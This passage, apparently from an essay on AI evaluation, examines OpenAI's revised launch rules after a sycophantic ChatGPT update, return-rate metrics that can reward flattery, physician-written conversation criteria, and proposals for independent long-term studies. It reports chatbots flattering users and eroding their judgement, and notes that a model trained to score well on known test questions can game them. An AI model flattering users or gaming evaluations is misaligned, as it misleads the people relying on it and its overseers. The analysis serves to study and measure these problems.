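According to OpenAI's later account, the safety tests that could block a release before the update mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company measured problems such as hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It said it would now treat these problems, along with reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only a proxy or testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional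 "alpha" stage for some releases, in which volunteers would try a model early.

Under this policy, the expert testers' doubts could have stopped the April launch. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to put automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of those doubts. But some testers were more concerned about the model's tone than about flattery. If OpenAI blocked every model that prompted a vague complaint, it would probably reject some good ones. The policy's value depends on how often the testers are right, which OpenAI could estimate by recording their doubts and comparing them with later problems.

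OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. OpenAI reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and regards this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. Returning is a later signal than a thumbs-up, but it can also favour flattery. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to use the flattering model again. Someone may come back every day because the advice works or because she no longer trusts her own judgement, and both count as success when the measure is the return rate.

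Other changes in the August post rely less on users' immediate reactions. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI said the chatbot would soon help people think through major personal decisions instead of telling them what to do. More than 90 physicians in over 30 countries helped write criteria for judging whole conversations, which can reveal a problem that develops over several replies. Physicians also have knowledge that doesn't come from the chatbot, but they still have to predict what the user will do afterwards.

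These posts state policies, and none includes results showing that users are better off. OpenAI doesn't report ratings collected weeks later, results from a long-run holdout or the number of launches it blocked under the new rules. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude is more informative because it reports how often conversations might distort a user's judgement. If Anthropic repeated the study with the same method after each major release, outsiders could see whether the rates were falling. But the study measured only what was visible in the conversations and did not test whether a change in training helped.

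Sigerson and colleagues want a more systematic public record of how effects change over time on online platforms. For chatbots, there is also a case for having outsiders measure these effects, because a company that chooses the proxy, runs the test and reports the result has a reason to prefer a flattering measure. Independent researchers could recruit volunteers, have the company randomly assign them to an old or new model, and ask about their decisions and relationships several months later. The researchers would need the company to keep the old model running, and they would have to keep some of their questions secret so that the company couldn't train its next model to do well on them.
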